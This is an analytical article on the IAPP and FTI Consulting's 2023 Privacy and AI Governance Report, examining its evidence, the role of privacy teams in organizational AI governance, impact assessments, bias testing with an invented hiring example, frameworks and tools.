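# The IAPP Privacy and AI Governance Report of 2023

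## What the report is and how its evidence was gathered

The *Privacy and AI Governance Report* is a study of how organizations had begun to control their own use of artificial intelligence, and how far they relied on their existing privacy work to do it. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) published it in January 2023 with FTI Consulting, a business consultancy that sells AI governance services, among others. The IAPP is a not-for-profit association, founded in 2000, for people who look after personal data inside companies, public bodies and law firms. It runs conferences, trains and certifies its members, and publishes research on their work.

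Katharina Koerner, then the IAPP's principal researcher for technology, wrote the study with Jake Frazier, a senior managing director who headed information governance, privacy and security at FTI. They took as settled seven responsible AI principles on which most published guidelines agree: privacy, accountability, robustness, security, explainability, fairness and human oversight. They wanted to know how companies change their processes to follow these principles, and where this new work overlaps with existing privacy work. Other researchers had documented the growing effort to manage AI responsibly, but Koerner and Frazier believed nobody had looked closely at what existing privacy programs contributed to it. Their best-known finding is that more than half of organizations were building AI governance on top of these programs.

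### Terms

The report covers AI governance within organizations, meaning the rules, roles and checks by which an organization controls how it develops, buys and uses AI. Koerner said on Meru Data's podcast *Simplify for Success* that some people use the term to mean regulation, some even international law, and others the guidelines that an organization sets for itself.

A privacy program consists of the staff, policies and procedures an organization uses to meet its duties over personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Much of its routine work goes into privacy impact assessments, in which the organization checks, and records in writing, the risks to people before it uses their data in a new way. An algorithmic impact assessment is a similar check on an AI system, but it covers harms such as bias as well as privacy. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Google Join AI Advisory Board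 to Prep Oversight Teams* illustrates the difference with lending. A privacy assessment of a new loan product covers what happens to the data the lender holds, while an assessment of the AI behind it would also cover whether automated decisions perpetuate discrimination among borrowers.

The findings refer repeatedly to privacy-enhancing technologies and model inventories. Privacy-enhancing technologies are methods that let an organization use data while revealing less about individuals. Differential privacy, for example, adds a measured amount of random noise to a calculation so that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's record was included. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stay in separate places, such as hospitals or phones, and sends only the model's updates to a central server. A model inventory is a central list of the AI models that an organization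 is using or developing. Nina Bryant and Meredith Brown of FTI Consulting, writing for the IAPP, suggest that privacy teams add each AI system to the registers they already keep, along with its data sources, level of risk and the tests it undergoes.

Privacy teams can be expected to play a part in AI governance because privacy law already contains several of the responsible AI principles. For example, when a bank in the European Union uses a model to decide on loan applications, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires it to process applicants' data fairly, keep the data secure and be able to demonstrate that it complies. If the decision is fully automated, the bank must also give applicants meaningful information about the logic behind it. The bank therefore has legal duties of fairness, security, accountability and a form of explainability, whether or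 not it has adopted responsible AI principles. Koerner went further in the podcast, arguing that privacy regulation already covers most of the principles.

But the overlap has limits. A model that a manufacturer trains to spot cracks in turbine blades may process no personal data, in which case privacy law hardly applies. Robustness and human oversight still matter a great deal. Even in the bank, a privacy team that knows how to document the use of income data may not know how to test a model for bias.

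### Interviews and a retreat

The report's evidence came from two sources. For one, Koerner and Frazier interviewed people at technology, life sciences, telecommunication, banking, staffing and retail organizations in North America, Europe and Asia. They asked about governance, risk, processes, tools and skills. They wanted to find out how far each organization had got with responsible AI in each area, and how it coordinated, or planned to coordinate, the new functions and policies with its privacy processes.

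The other part of the evidence came from 120 people who took part in facilitated workshops and interactive survey sessions at the IAPP's annual Leadership Retreat in July 2022. The IAPP calls them "privacy thought leaders", and they included chief privacy officers, lawyers, product managers, and technologists such as data scientists and AI engineers. According to the IAPP (2023), the following year's retreat brought together experts in privacy and AI for two days in Portsmouth, New Hampshire.

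Neither publisher gives the number of interviews in its public description of the study. Readers must register to download the full text, FTI Technology's *2023 Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023). The number matters because the study covers six industries on three continents, which makes eighteen combinations, and a handful of interviews would leave most of them empty. By comparison, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that later studied how companies assess AI risks, gave the size of its group when it announced its findings, over 60 private-sector stakeholders.

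It is also unclear from the public descriptions which percentages come from the interviews, which from the retreat, and which from both. In the podcast, Koerner described the organizations behind the percentages as those "we talked to", and it is probably safest to read every figure in the study as referring to that group.

### How much the percentages can bear

Interviews of this kind are a good way to learn that a practice exists and how it works. If a company explains that it has added questions on AI to its privacy assessments, then at least one company does so, and others can copy the method. Whether the interviews can also show how common the practice is among organizations in general depends more on how participants were selected than on what they said.

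It helps to begin with the most generous assumption, that the 120 people at the retreat were a random sample of all the people in comparable jobs. Suppose all of them answered a question and 60% said yes. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share that said yes and n the number of answers. With p = 0.6 and n = 120 this is 1.96 × √(0.24/120), or about 0.088. The true share could then plausibly lie anywhere between 51% and 69%. A finding of "60%" would support the statement that a majority said yes, though only just.

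Some findings come from only some of the respondents. The IAPP says on the study's own page that more than 50% of organizations build on their privacy programs. When it announced its AI Governance Center in May 2023, the IAPP (2023) gave the same figure as a share of "respondents designing AI governance approaches", which excludes everyone who had not started. If, say, 60 of the 120 had started, the margin around a figure of 50% would grow to almost 13 points either way, and the true share could easily be well under half. In Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance* (2023), the IAPP's president, J. Trevor Hughes, described what appears to be the same study even more loosely, as a survey of IAPP members.

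All of this assumes random sampling, but the participants were not a random sample. Employers that take privacy seriously enough to send people to the retreat are also more likely to have a mature privacy program and to have thought about AI. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 30% of all organizations have written guidelines for AI, and those organizations are three times as likely as the rest to send someone. The share with guidelines among organizations at the retreat would then be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. The margin of error does not account for this bias, and a larger retreat would not remove it. With 1,200 participants, the share would still be about 56%, but the margin of error would be narrower and therefore more misleading.

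There are also smaller sources of error. Workshop participants hear one another's views before they vote, and two colleagues from one company may describe the same program, so 120 answers can carry less information than 120 independent ones. A chief privacy officer may also not know what the data science team is doing. This weakness matters in a study of how AI governance relates to privacy, because privacy experts were the largest group of experts taking part, and organizations where AI governance had developed without them would have been the easiest to miss.

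The reported figures also call for caution because so many are multiples of ten. CPO Magazine's *IAPP Report*, a news summary of the study, lists shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 80%, and the IAPP's own page adds 60%. With 120 answers, only about one possible count in eleven yields an exact multiple of ten. This pattern suggests that either someone rounded heavily or the base was far smaller than 120. With ten organizations, for example, every share would be a multiple of ten. The formula above is crude for a sample that small, but it would give a margin of about 30 points around 60%. The published descriptions do not settle which explanation is right, but in either case a ten-point difference between two of the study's figures means very little.

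The retreat took place four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Koerner recalled compiling the study that same year. CPO Magazine introduced the report against the background of ChatGPT's sudden fame, so readers could easily mistake it for a response to generative AI. In mid-2022, participants mostly had to govern AI that specialists built or bought for a defined purpose, such as scoring applicants or predicting demand. A chatbot that any employee can open in a browser poses a different problem, because an organization may not know that its staff are using it.

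In the IAPP's yearly survey of privacy teams, the share of respondents who named AI governance as a strategic priority rose from 20% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, moving it from ninth place to second. The Privacy and AI Governance Report describes organizations shortly before this increase.

### Reports with similar names

That yearly survey belongs to another series, which the IAPP produces with the accounting and consulting firm EY. Two of the series' publications from late 2023 are easy to confuse with the study by Koerner and Frazier. CPO Magazine may have made this mistake when it called their study "annual".

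The first is the *IAPP-EY Privacy Governance Report 2023*, which the IAPP (2023) published in November. It is mainly about privacy teams, their budgets, reporting lines and confidence in their own compliance, and ends with a short preview of the AI results. The second appeared on 5 December 2023 and deals with AI throughout. LaLonde and Kanthasamy explain in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* that the IAPP received so many answers on AI that it decided to publish them separately.

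Both publications rest on one questionnaire, the spring 2023 survey. The IAPP asked its members worldwide 43 questions over five weeks between May and July 2023, and more than 500 people from over 50 countries and territories replied. This is a better basis for percentages than a retreat and an undisclosed number of interviews, because everyone was asked the same questions and the number of replies is public. With that many replies, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 4.4 points for a share of 50%. However, the respondents were IAPP members who chose to answer, and the IAPP's account of its method doesn't include a response rate.

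Some of the survey's subgroups are also very small. The IAPP breaks many results down by sector, and the legal sector's figures are 11%, 22%, 33%, 44%, 56% and 78%. These are all multiples of one-ninth, rounded, so the legal subgroup almost certainly had nine people.

Readers could confuse the sources for two reasons. LaLonde and Kanthasamy quote figures from the 2023 report in their introduction, directly before results from their own survey. The figure of 60% is also prominent in both the 2023 report and the December announcement from the IAPP (2023), but it measures different things. In the report, it is the share of respondents whose organizations had published guidelines for the ethical use of AI. In the announcement, it is the share of organizations that had set up a dedicated AI governance function or would probably do so within twelve months.

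The IAPP and FTI worked together again the following year on *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024), a guide to the law, risks and tools for people who already run AI governance programs. Koerner and Frazier had set out to learn whether privacy teams could take on that work.

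## Who is responsible for AI governance, and the role of privacy teams

Privacy staff can run an organization's AI governance or contribute to it while another department runs it. An organization can also reuse its privacy procedures for AI, with or without involving the people who wrote them. For example, a data science team could copy the privacy team's assessment form and add questions about bias without involving that team, or a privacy lawyer could sit on an AI committee that writes all its procedures from scratch.

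The IAPP's page for the 2023 report mixes three ideas: privacy teams leading AI governance, organizations reusing their privacy programs for it, and privacy teams contributing to it. The IAPP opens by asking the privacy field "will you lead the way?" and says readers will learn, among other things, whether privacy can "support the responsibility of governing AI". The headline finding, that more than 50% of organizations are building on "existing, mature privacy programs", is about reuse. A separate takeaway about collaboration between AI governance and privacy governance concerns contribution. The published figures don't include the share of organizations in which privacy staff were in charge, so the headline finding is not evidence that most privacy teams ran AI governance in 2022.

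Case studies in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) illustrate the difference. IBM gave its Chief Privacy Office the job of making sure the company developed and used AI responsibly, and later renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office then extended a program it had built to track privacy impact assessments, so IBM's privacy staff both led the work and reused their own tools. At Mastercard, the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council that reviews potentially high-risk uses. Cohere, a startup that develops AI models, has instead given the lead to a Responsible Machine Learning team made up of engineers and legal, policy and product staff.

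### How far organizations had got

According to CPO Magazine's account of the 2023 report, 10% of respondents had no plans for AI governance, 70% were about to start or were working through implementation, and 20% were furthest along. The middle group is broad enough that it could include both a company that has only scheduled its first meeting on AI and one that is about to finish rolling out its policies.

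How these shares fit with the headline depends on its base, which is sometimes all organizations and sometimes, as in LaLonde and Kanthasamy's report, only respondents designing an approach to AI governance. Suppose the narrower base means the 90% who had plans or work under way. Just over half of them would be just over

0.5 × 90% = 45%

of all respondents, which could well be a minority. This is only an illustration, because the IAPP's public descriptions don't define who counts as designing an approach. If respondents who were merely about to start don't count, the share of the whole would be lower still.

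CPO Magazine also writes that the most successful 20% were those building on strong privacy programs. If the illustrative 45% is right, at least another 25% of respondents had built on privacy programs without being among the furthest along. That group could be much smaller with a narrower base, perhaps little more than 5% if only half of all respondents were designing an approach. The figures therefore don't show how often a mature privacy program was enough to make an organization one of the most successful.

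### Maturity and closeness to privacy

The IAPP claims more broadly that "higher AI maturity shows close alignment with privacy". It reports that organizations that could clearly explain their AI governance model said they worked closely with privacy governance, and often built on their privacy programs.

A good privacy program could plausibly lead to AI governance because the company already knows where much of its data is, and its staff are used to having someone check a project before launch. Mastercard's history fits this explanation. Its privacy and data strategy teams worked together on complying with the General Data Protection Regulation and saw early on that AI would need a governance framework. In 2022, after almost five years of cooperation, the company combined them in a single AI governance program.

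But Mastercard is a large company in a heavily regulated industry, and such companies have the money and the motive to do both things well. The IAPP's 2025 report suggests that larger organizations are much more likely to work on AI governance. Organizations with annual revenue below $100 million made up 39% of those not working on it but only 15% of those that were. Since 77% of all the organizations were working on it, about 56% of these small organizations must have been. The same calculation for organizations with revenue above $60 billion gives about 96%.

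Privacy spending also rises with organization size. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* puts the average privacy budget at about $486,000 for organizations with revenue of $101 million to $999 million, and about $2.4 million for those with $9 billion to $19.9 billion. So privacy programs and AI governance would tend to appear together in any sample that mixes small and large organizations, even if privacy programs did nothing for AI governance. A fair test would compare organizations of similar size in the same industry, but the 2023 report's published findings include no such comparison.

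The choice of participants could produce the same pattern. Koerner and Frazier drew heavily on privacy leaders, and the IAPP's description of maturity depends partly on how clearly someone could explain their organization's governance model. A privacy officer can explain it best if the privacy team helped build it. If data scientists ran a thorough program on their own, the same officer might describe it vaguely, and the organization would look immature.

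Causation could also run the other way, since an organization that uses a lot of AI will have more problems with personal data and more reason to involve its privacy team. The claim is therefore believable as a description of the people Koerner and Frazier spoke to, but it is weak evidence that involving privacy staff more closely would improve AI governance.

### The case for privacy-led governance, and its limits

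Bryant and Brown, the FTI consultants who wrote for the IAPP, argue on practical grounds that privacy officers should have a central role. Many organizations already feel overwhelmed by vendor checks, security reviews and privacy assessments, and don't want more. Adding questions about AI to an existing check is easier than creating a new one. Privacy teams often have maps of how personal data move through the organization, which they can extend to AI systems. They also know the relevant law. For example, many privacy laws let people opt out of automated decisions, and people can only use that right if the organization tells them how it makes those decisions. FTI sells help with this work, but Bryant and Brown acknowledge that several parts of a business often share responsibility for AI governance.

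Privacy leaders also tend to have access to senior management. In the spring 2023 survey, the IAPP found that the most senior privacy employee reported to the general counsel at 32% of organizations, to the chief compliance officer at 16% and to the chief executive at 15%. In addition, 86% of respondents said their privacy team regularly worked with at least three other teams. A new AI governance unit would have to build these connections from nothing. However, when the IAPP asked which three teams they worked with most, 62% of respondents chose legal and compliance and only 13% chose product development, which makes many of the important decisions at a company that builds AI into its products.

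The IAPP's *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024), a diagram of the two fields with a reading list, shows the limits of privacy expertise. Impact assessments, risk management, security and incident response are part of both fields. Intellectual property, the governance of computing power and knowledge of machine learning are part of AI governance alone, while the restriction to personal data applies only to privacy.

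AI can do harm without using personal data. For example, a shop's chatbot that knows nothing about a customer could still injure them by telling them to mix two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when combined. A privacy assessment usually starts with the question of what personal data a project will use. If it will use none, the assessment may end there, before anyone has tested the chatbot's advice.

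Technical testing is another difficulty. To check whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, someone has to decide what counts as qualified, find suitable test data, run the model and work out whether any difference could be due to chance. A lawyer skilled at privacy assessments may never have done any of this. The companies in the IAPP's case studies dealt with this by bringing in people with other skills. IBM needed technical specialists to adapt its privacy system, and Mastercard's core AI governance team includes data scientists as well as lawyers and compliance officers.

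Privacy teams may also lack the time. The IAPP's 2024 privacy report estimates that organizations handle an average of nearly 5,000 privacy requests and assessments a year. Four in five respondents said their privacy function had taken on duties beyond privacy, and the IAPP warns that extra work without extra staff or skills could lead to burnout and missed targets. Privacy teams also seem to be shrinking. In its *State of Privacy 2026* report, ISACA, an association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, found a median privacy team of five among more than 1,800 respondents, down from eight a year earlier.

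### Who leads, according to later surveys

IAPP documents give different figures for the share of privacy teams that had AI duties in the spring 2023 survey. The November report and the December 2023 press release both give 57%. The November report also gives 55% for legal and compliance teams and 50% for security teams, so privacy was only slightly ahead. A one-page IAPP summary (2024) gives 63% for privacy teams and reports that the privacy function led AI governance at 16% of organizations.

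None of these documents explains the difference, but it may depend on how the IAPP counted the teams that led. Suppose that 57% is the share with additional duties among organizations where privacy did not lead. The total would then be

16% + 0.57 × 84% ≈ 64%

and rounding could account for the last point. In the 2025 report, the IAPP did leave out the functions already in charge when it counted those that would become more involved, which makes this explanation more likely, though it remains a guess. In answer to another question in the spring 2023 survey, 49% said that their privacy function designed or implemented policies on AI governance. Whichever figure is best, about half or more of privacy teams were contributing by mid-2023, while only about one in six was in charge.

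In the spring of 2024, the IAPP again asked who was responsible for AI governance. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories answered 25 survey questions on AI governance, and seven companies provided case studies. The IAPP published the results as the 2025 report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The answers were about a year old when Treasury & Risk (2025) covered the report in April 2025.

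Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance at 22% of organizations, as did legal and compliance teams. IT followed with 17%, data governance with 10%, ethics and compliance with 6% and security with 5%. Privacy's share rose from 16% to 22%, which is more than the 4.5 points or so that chance alone could easily produce between two random samples of this size. But these samples were not random, and the IAPP may not have counted the same organizations each time. There is no sign that privacy teams' contribution to AI governance grew, since the IAPP's 2024 privacy report found that 55% of respondents worked in privacy functions with AI governance duties. Privacy led at less than a quarter of organizations, even though the IAPP's surveys probably overstate that share because they mainly reach privacy professionals.

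Who leads AI governance can also depend on staff changes rather than on who is best suited. At the staffing company Randstad, responsibility moved gradually from IT towards privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left.

The IAPP concludes from the 2024 survey that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are probably better choices than IT to lead AI governance. Where privacy teams had primary responsibility, 67% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organization could comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The figure was 74% where ethics and compliance led, 36% where IT led, and 52% among all respondents.

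The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 52% is a share of all respondents, including the 23% who said the Act did not apply to their organization. Without them, 52 out of 77, or about 68%, were confident. If, for illustration, the Act did not apply to 5% of the privacy-led organizations, their figure would be 67 out of 95, or about 71%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to three.

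Other differences between the groups could explain much of the remaining gap. Companies where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 overall, and the survey probably included only about 40 of them. IT led at 28% of the organizations that did not use AI, and those organizations had less reason to prepare for the Act. Many respondents in privacy-led organizations were presumably also rating their own department's work on a law that had not yet entered into force. The survey therefore gives little reason to prefer one department over another.

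*Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, AdExchanger's spring 2026 interview with Ashley Casovan, the managing director of the AI Governance Center, wrongly presents the 67% figure as the share of companies where privacy has primary responsibility for AI governance. The 2025 report puts that share at 22%. The mistake is easy to make because the IAPP's infographic prints 67% beside the words "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function".

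There is little evidence from outside the IAPP. The Future of Privacy Forum's study of more than 60 companies found that chief privacy officers increasingly lead AI governance but still need support from other departments, according to a summary in Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*. The forum is also a privacy organization, so its contacts may have the same bias as the IAPP's.

The IAPP has since widened its questions. For the *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) surveyed more than 600 people in 45 countries and territories between April and June 2025. They argue that organizations can no longer treat digital governance as a matter for privacy alone. Their public summary has no new figure for who leads AI governance. *IAPP's 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance, reports that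 the digital governance framework included privacy at 81% of organizations and AI governance at 68%. These figures show what the frameworks cover, but not who is in charge of AI governance.

Casovan told AdExchanger that there was still no consistent model, and acknowledged that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". Casovan said that in some organizations privacy staff have added AI governance to their existing work, while in others the privacy lead now works almost entirely on AI governance and someone else has taken over privacy. One respondent might describe the second arrangement as privacy-led and another as a separate AI governance function.

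## Risks, assessments, frameworks and tools

Whichever department leads AI governance has to decide which AI systems to check, what to check them for and how. Most organizations in the 2023 report had published guidelines on the ethical use of AI, but few had worked out these practical steps.

### The three highest-ranked risks

Participants ranked harmful bias as the leading risk, with bad governance close behind. A lack of legal clarity came third, with fewer mentions.

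According to *AI and Privacy Risks in Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the privacy software vendor TrustArc, harmful bias meant bias that harms people or violates their privacy rights, such as through discriminatory decisions about housing, finance, education or insurance. CPO Magazine reports that most participants thought such bias highly probable. They asked for consistent definitions of harm, indicators that a model might be biased, clear guidelines on what fairness requires, and common tools and standards for detecting bias. The definitions have to come first because software can calculate how often a model turns down men and women, but someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and whether to compare all applicants or only the qualified ones.

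Bad governance meant having no clear strategy for the risks of processing personal data in AI systems, or applying privacy principles weakly. Participants from privacy programs were unsure how two of these principles, data minimization and purpose specification, would apply to AI. The first means collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, and the second means stating that purpose beforehand. A team training a model often doesn't know which data will be useful until it has tried them, and it may want to reuse data the company collected for another purpose. Participants wanted strategies tailored to these risks, and staff training on AI assessments and on who was responsible for what.

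Organizations worried about legal clarity because they couldn't be sure their methods would satisfy regulators in several jurisdictions. Regulators might require different statistical tests, and there were no uniform benchmarks. Quite a few organizations also said they poorly understood AI and what their duties would be.

The ranking is hard to use for setting priorities because it mixes different kinds of problems. Biased decisions harm people directly, bad governance makes bias and many other harms more likely, and unclear law is something a company can do little about. The ranking also reflects who took part. A group of security engineers might have put more weight on attacks against AI systems, which TrustArc lists only among the related risks.

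### Guidelines without instructions

The IAPP reports that 60% of respondents' organizations had published guidelines for the ethical use of AI, either internally or externally. But 80% of respondents said that high-level declarations had not yet led to requirements that developers could easily understand. For example, a company might promise in its guidelines that its AI will treat people fairly, but its developers need more specific instructions, such as to compare a model's error rates for men and women before release and delay the release if they differ by more than an agreed amount.

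Together, the two figures suggest that few organizations had usable requirements. If the 80% refers to all respondents, at most 20% had them, which is a third of the 60% with guidelines. If it refers only to those with guidelines, 20% of that 60% had them, or 12% of all respondents.

Guidelines are much easier to write than requirements for developers, which force a committee to decide how to measure a principle such as fairness rather than just agree that it matters. This difficulty seems to have lasted. In the IAPP's spring 2024 survey, 39% of respondents said their organization did not clearly define its expectations for AI or follow up on them, and 61% named a lack of tangible metrics as a challenge in reporting on AI governance.

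### Deciding which systems to assess

Only 30% of respondents had a formal process for deciding when an AI system needs an assessment. Some of these organizations assessed an AI application whenever it used personal data, and others whenever someone added a data source. In some, an AI assessment also triggered a privacy assessment.

All of these rules have gaps. A rule based on personal data does not cover harmful systems that use none. A rule based on new data sources applies when a retailer adds location data to its sales forecasts, but not when it takes a model built to predict which customers will leave and uses it, on the same data, to decide who gets a discount. Linking the two assessments makes the privacy team less likely to miss a project, but something else still has to start the AI assessment.

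Two years later, the IAPP described a broader process at Mastercard. The company's AI governance team screens its AI initiatives and concentrates on higher-risk ones that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. One check may not be enough, because a system can change after launch. The Future of Privacy Forum's full report on AI impact assessments describes a trend towards assessing a system at several points in its life.

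A trigger also works only if the people who apply it know the system exists, and just 30% of respondents had a central model inventory. The IAPP's *Can the private sector catch up with government privacy assessments* explains that US federal agencies, by contrast, already had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses when the Office of Management and Budget drafted new AI guidance for them. The draft added impact assessments for systems that affect people's safety or rights.

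Companies still struggle to keep track of the AI they use. In the spring 2023 survey, LaLonde and Kanthasamy found that 57% of respondents who used AI lacked control over its deployment. Three years later, only 13% of 300 IT and security professionals had full visibility of the AI tools in their organizations, according to *AI visibility gap hits compliance teams, Drata finds* (Lagonsin, 2026). Drata, which commissioned that survey, sells compliance software, and full visibility is a stricter test than having an inventory. The two figures therefore don't show that the problem got worse, but they also don't suggest that most organizations had solved it.

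### Building on privacy impact assessments

Koerner and Frazier (2023) reported in *Report on responsible AI and privacy governance*, a web conference about their findings, that 40% of organizations build algorithmic impact assessments on top of privacy impact assessments. FTI Consulting's *Findings From the Report on Responsible AI and Privacy Governance* repeats the figure. But CPO Magazine gives the figure as 40% of "those that are working", which would be 36% of all respondents if that group excludes only those with no plans for AI governance.

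LaLonde and Kanthasamy describe the finding differently again, as "more than 40%" using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. A company could do this by using its ordinary privacy form for every AI project, even if the form has no questions about bias. Some of the other 60% or so may have written a separate AI assessment, and others may have had none.

By extending the privacy assessment, organizations avoided creating a new check and worked around a lack of examples to copy. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a study of how impact assessments developed in other fields, describes the content of algorithmic impact assessments as still "under-specified". The Future of Privacy Forum later found that a growing number of companies were trying to fit AI assessments into existing risk processes, including those for privacy.

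The main objection is that organizations may copy the weaknesses of the older assessments along with their strengths. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, which compares impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights, warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics. An organization that assesses itself and decides which harms to measure can easily overlook harms that the people affected would have pointed out.

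### An illustration: ranking job applicants

Suppose a logistics company in the EU wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants, so that recruiters interview only those near the top. The company and all its numbers are invented.

The tool could pass every point of a privacy impact assessment and still treat women unfairly. The assessment would cover what data the tool uses, the company's legal basis for using that data, and whether applicants know about the tool. It would also cover who can see the scores, how long the company keeps them, whether the vendor may train its own products on the applications, and whether the tool makes decisions without human involvement, which the General Data Protection Regulation restricts.

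An algorithmic impact assessment therefore has to include a test of the tool's results. EPIC's *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), a comparison of legal requirements by a US privacy group, counts bias testing, data quality checks, performance audits and plans to reduce risks among the essentials. Suppose the company tries the tool on old applications, after experienced recruiters have judged which applicants were qualified:

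| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 200 (40%) | 90 (36%) |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified but not shortlisted | 40 (20%) | 40 (40%) |

The tool shortlists women at 36/40, or 90%, of the rate for men. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough check for discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign, so the tool would pass. Yet it misses qualified women twice as often as qualified men. The company can't say whether the tool is acceptable until it has chosen a measure, and another company could choose a different one.

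The assessment must also cover human review. If recruiters read only the shortlisted applications, they will never see the 40 qualified women whom the tool left out, so they also need to read a sample of the low-ranked applications. Someone has to repeat the test regularly, because the vendor may update the model and the mix of applicants may change. The company may need the vendor's help to find the cause of the gap, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that many organizations struggle to get all the relevant information from developers and system providers.

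The bias test conflicts with data minimization because the company needs to know each applicant's sex to fill in the table, though it doesn't need that information to rank anyone. Testing by ethnicity is harder because the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using data on ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies.

The test also needs a lot of data. The 20-point gap in the last row is about 3.5 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many applicants, the same gap would be only 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The company would therefore want to keep rejected applications for longer, while its privacy team would normally want to delete them.

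One compromise is to let applicants choose whether to give this information, store it separately and let only the testers see it. The AI Act also contains an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The IAPP's *Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* lists an article on this exception among its resources on fairness.

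Many organizations in the 2023 report had trouble getting adequate training data while keeping their promises to minimize data. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 21% of respondents said the desire to use AI was making data minimization less of a priority.

### Frameworks and the EU timetable

Organizations that didn't want to invent their own method could turn to four published frameworks:

- The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It was still a draft when participants met in 2022, and NIST published the final version in January 2023.
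- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI is a questionnaire that an expert group published for the European Commission in 2020. Organizations use it to check their own systems against seven requirements, including human oversight, fairness and accountability.
- The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It goes through the stages of an AI system's life, lists risks to people's rights and suggests ways to reduce them.
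- Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, advises companies on internal responsibilities, human involvement in AI decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers.

All four are voluntary, and CPO Magazine notes that they differ substantially in how they define and assess risk. The logistics company could use the ICO's toolkit to produce a good record of its data protection risks, but it would need to look elsewhere for a wider view of the tool's effects.

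In the IAPP's spring 2023 survey, 42% of respondents were using the NIST framework to manage AI risk and 25% used no framework at all. NIST's lead may partly reflect where respondents worked, since 65% of organizations in the following year's survey had their headquarters in North America. "Using" a framework can also mean anything from borrowing its vocabulary to following every step.

A published framework is only a starting point for an organization's own rules. In Compliance Week's *CW survey* of 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit, more than 83% reported using AI, but only about 25% said their organizations had a strong governance framework.

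The number of rules and guidelines has grown quickly. Casovan and colleagues listed nearly 30 prominent laws, principles, standards and other initiatives in 2024. The AI Act is the most important new law for the logistics company because it classes AI for recruitment as high-risk. Developers' duties for such systems will include risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight.

These duties were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment and the other sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. Organizations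 that complained of legal uncertainty in 2022 have more time to prepare but have had to change their plans.

### Tools

Participants struggled to find suitable technical tools, and the IAPP gives consistent bias detection as an example. Some products didn't exist yet, and others were hard to find. Better software would have solved only part of the problem, because two vendors could test the logistics company's hiring tool correctly and still reach opposite conclusions if one used shortlisting rates and the other used the share of qualified applicants it missed.

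The IAPP reports that 80% of organizations did not have "new/privacy-enhancing technologies" in focus. The wording is vague, since an organization might use such a technology in one product without treating it as a priority. Still, few privacy leaders seem to have seen these technologies as a main part of their work on AI.

They can help with bias testing, within limits. An outside auditor could hold the data on applicants' ethnicity and give the logistics company only group totals, with random noise added as in differential privacy. The noise would hardly matter for a large group. But if a small minority had only ten qualified applicants and the tool missed four of them, noise of three in either direction could make the miss rate look like anything from 10% to 70%.

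Some companies built their own tools. Boston Consulting Group did so after comparing the products on the market and finding that none met its needs, according to the IAPP's 2025 report. Its system catalogs all internal and client projects, gives each an initial risk assessment before it starts, and records the full impact assessment if the project goes ahead. The company could justify the cost because it uses the system for many kinds of digital risk and for its clients' projects as well as its own. Few organizations have that much use for such a system. In the same report, 28% of respondents named missing or ineffective compliance technology as a challenge in delivering AI governance.

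The market has grown since then. In January 2026 the IAPP published *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (Casovan, 2026), a guide that sorts AI governance vendors into categories. For *RegTech Report 2026* (Jones, 2026), the IAPP surveyed more than 600 people from 50 countries and territories between February and April 2026 about the technology they use to comply with digital laws. Jones describes the adoption of management platforms and other specialized compliance tools as widespread. However, many organizations have built up complex collections of products that sometimes don't work together, and a growing number are considering changing vendors.

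These findings cover compliance with privacy, cybersecurity and other digital laws as well as AI governance, so they don't show that bias detection has become easier to buy. A management platform can store the logistics company's assessment and remind someone to repeat it, but it doesn't supply the testing skills a privacy team may lack.

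## The skills gap and the case for the AI Governance Center and the AIGP

The organizations in the 2023 report were short of tools and talent, which CPO Magazine calls the main obstacle they faced. The IAPP describes staff training and cultural change as "in their infancy", though momentum was growing as organizations built products on AI. Privacy, compliance and IT security departments were already struggling to hire, and AI governance looked likely to have the same problem.

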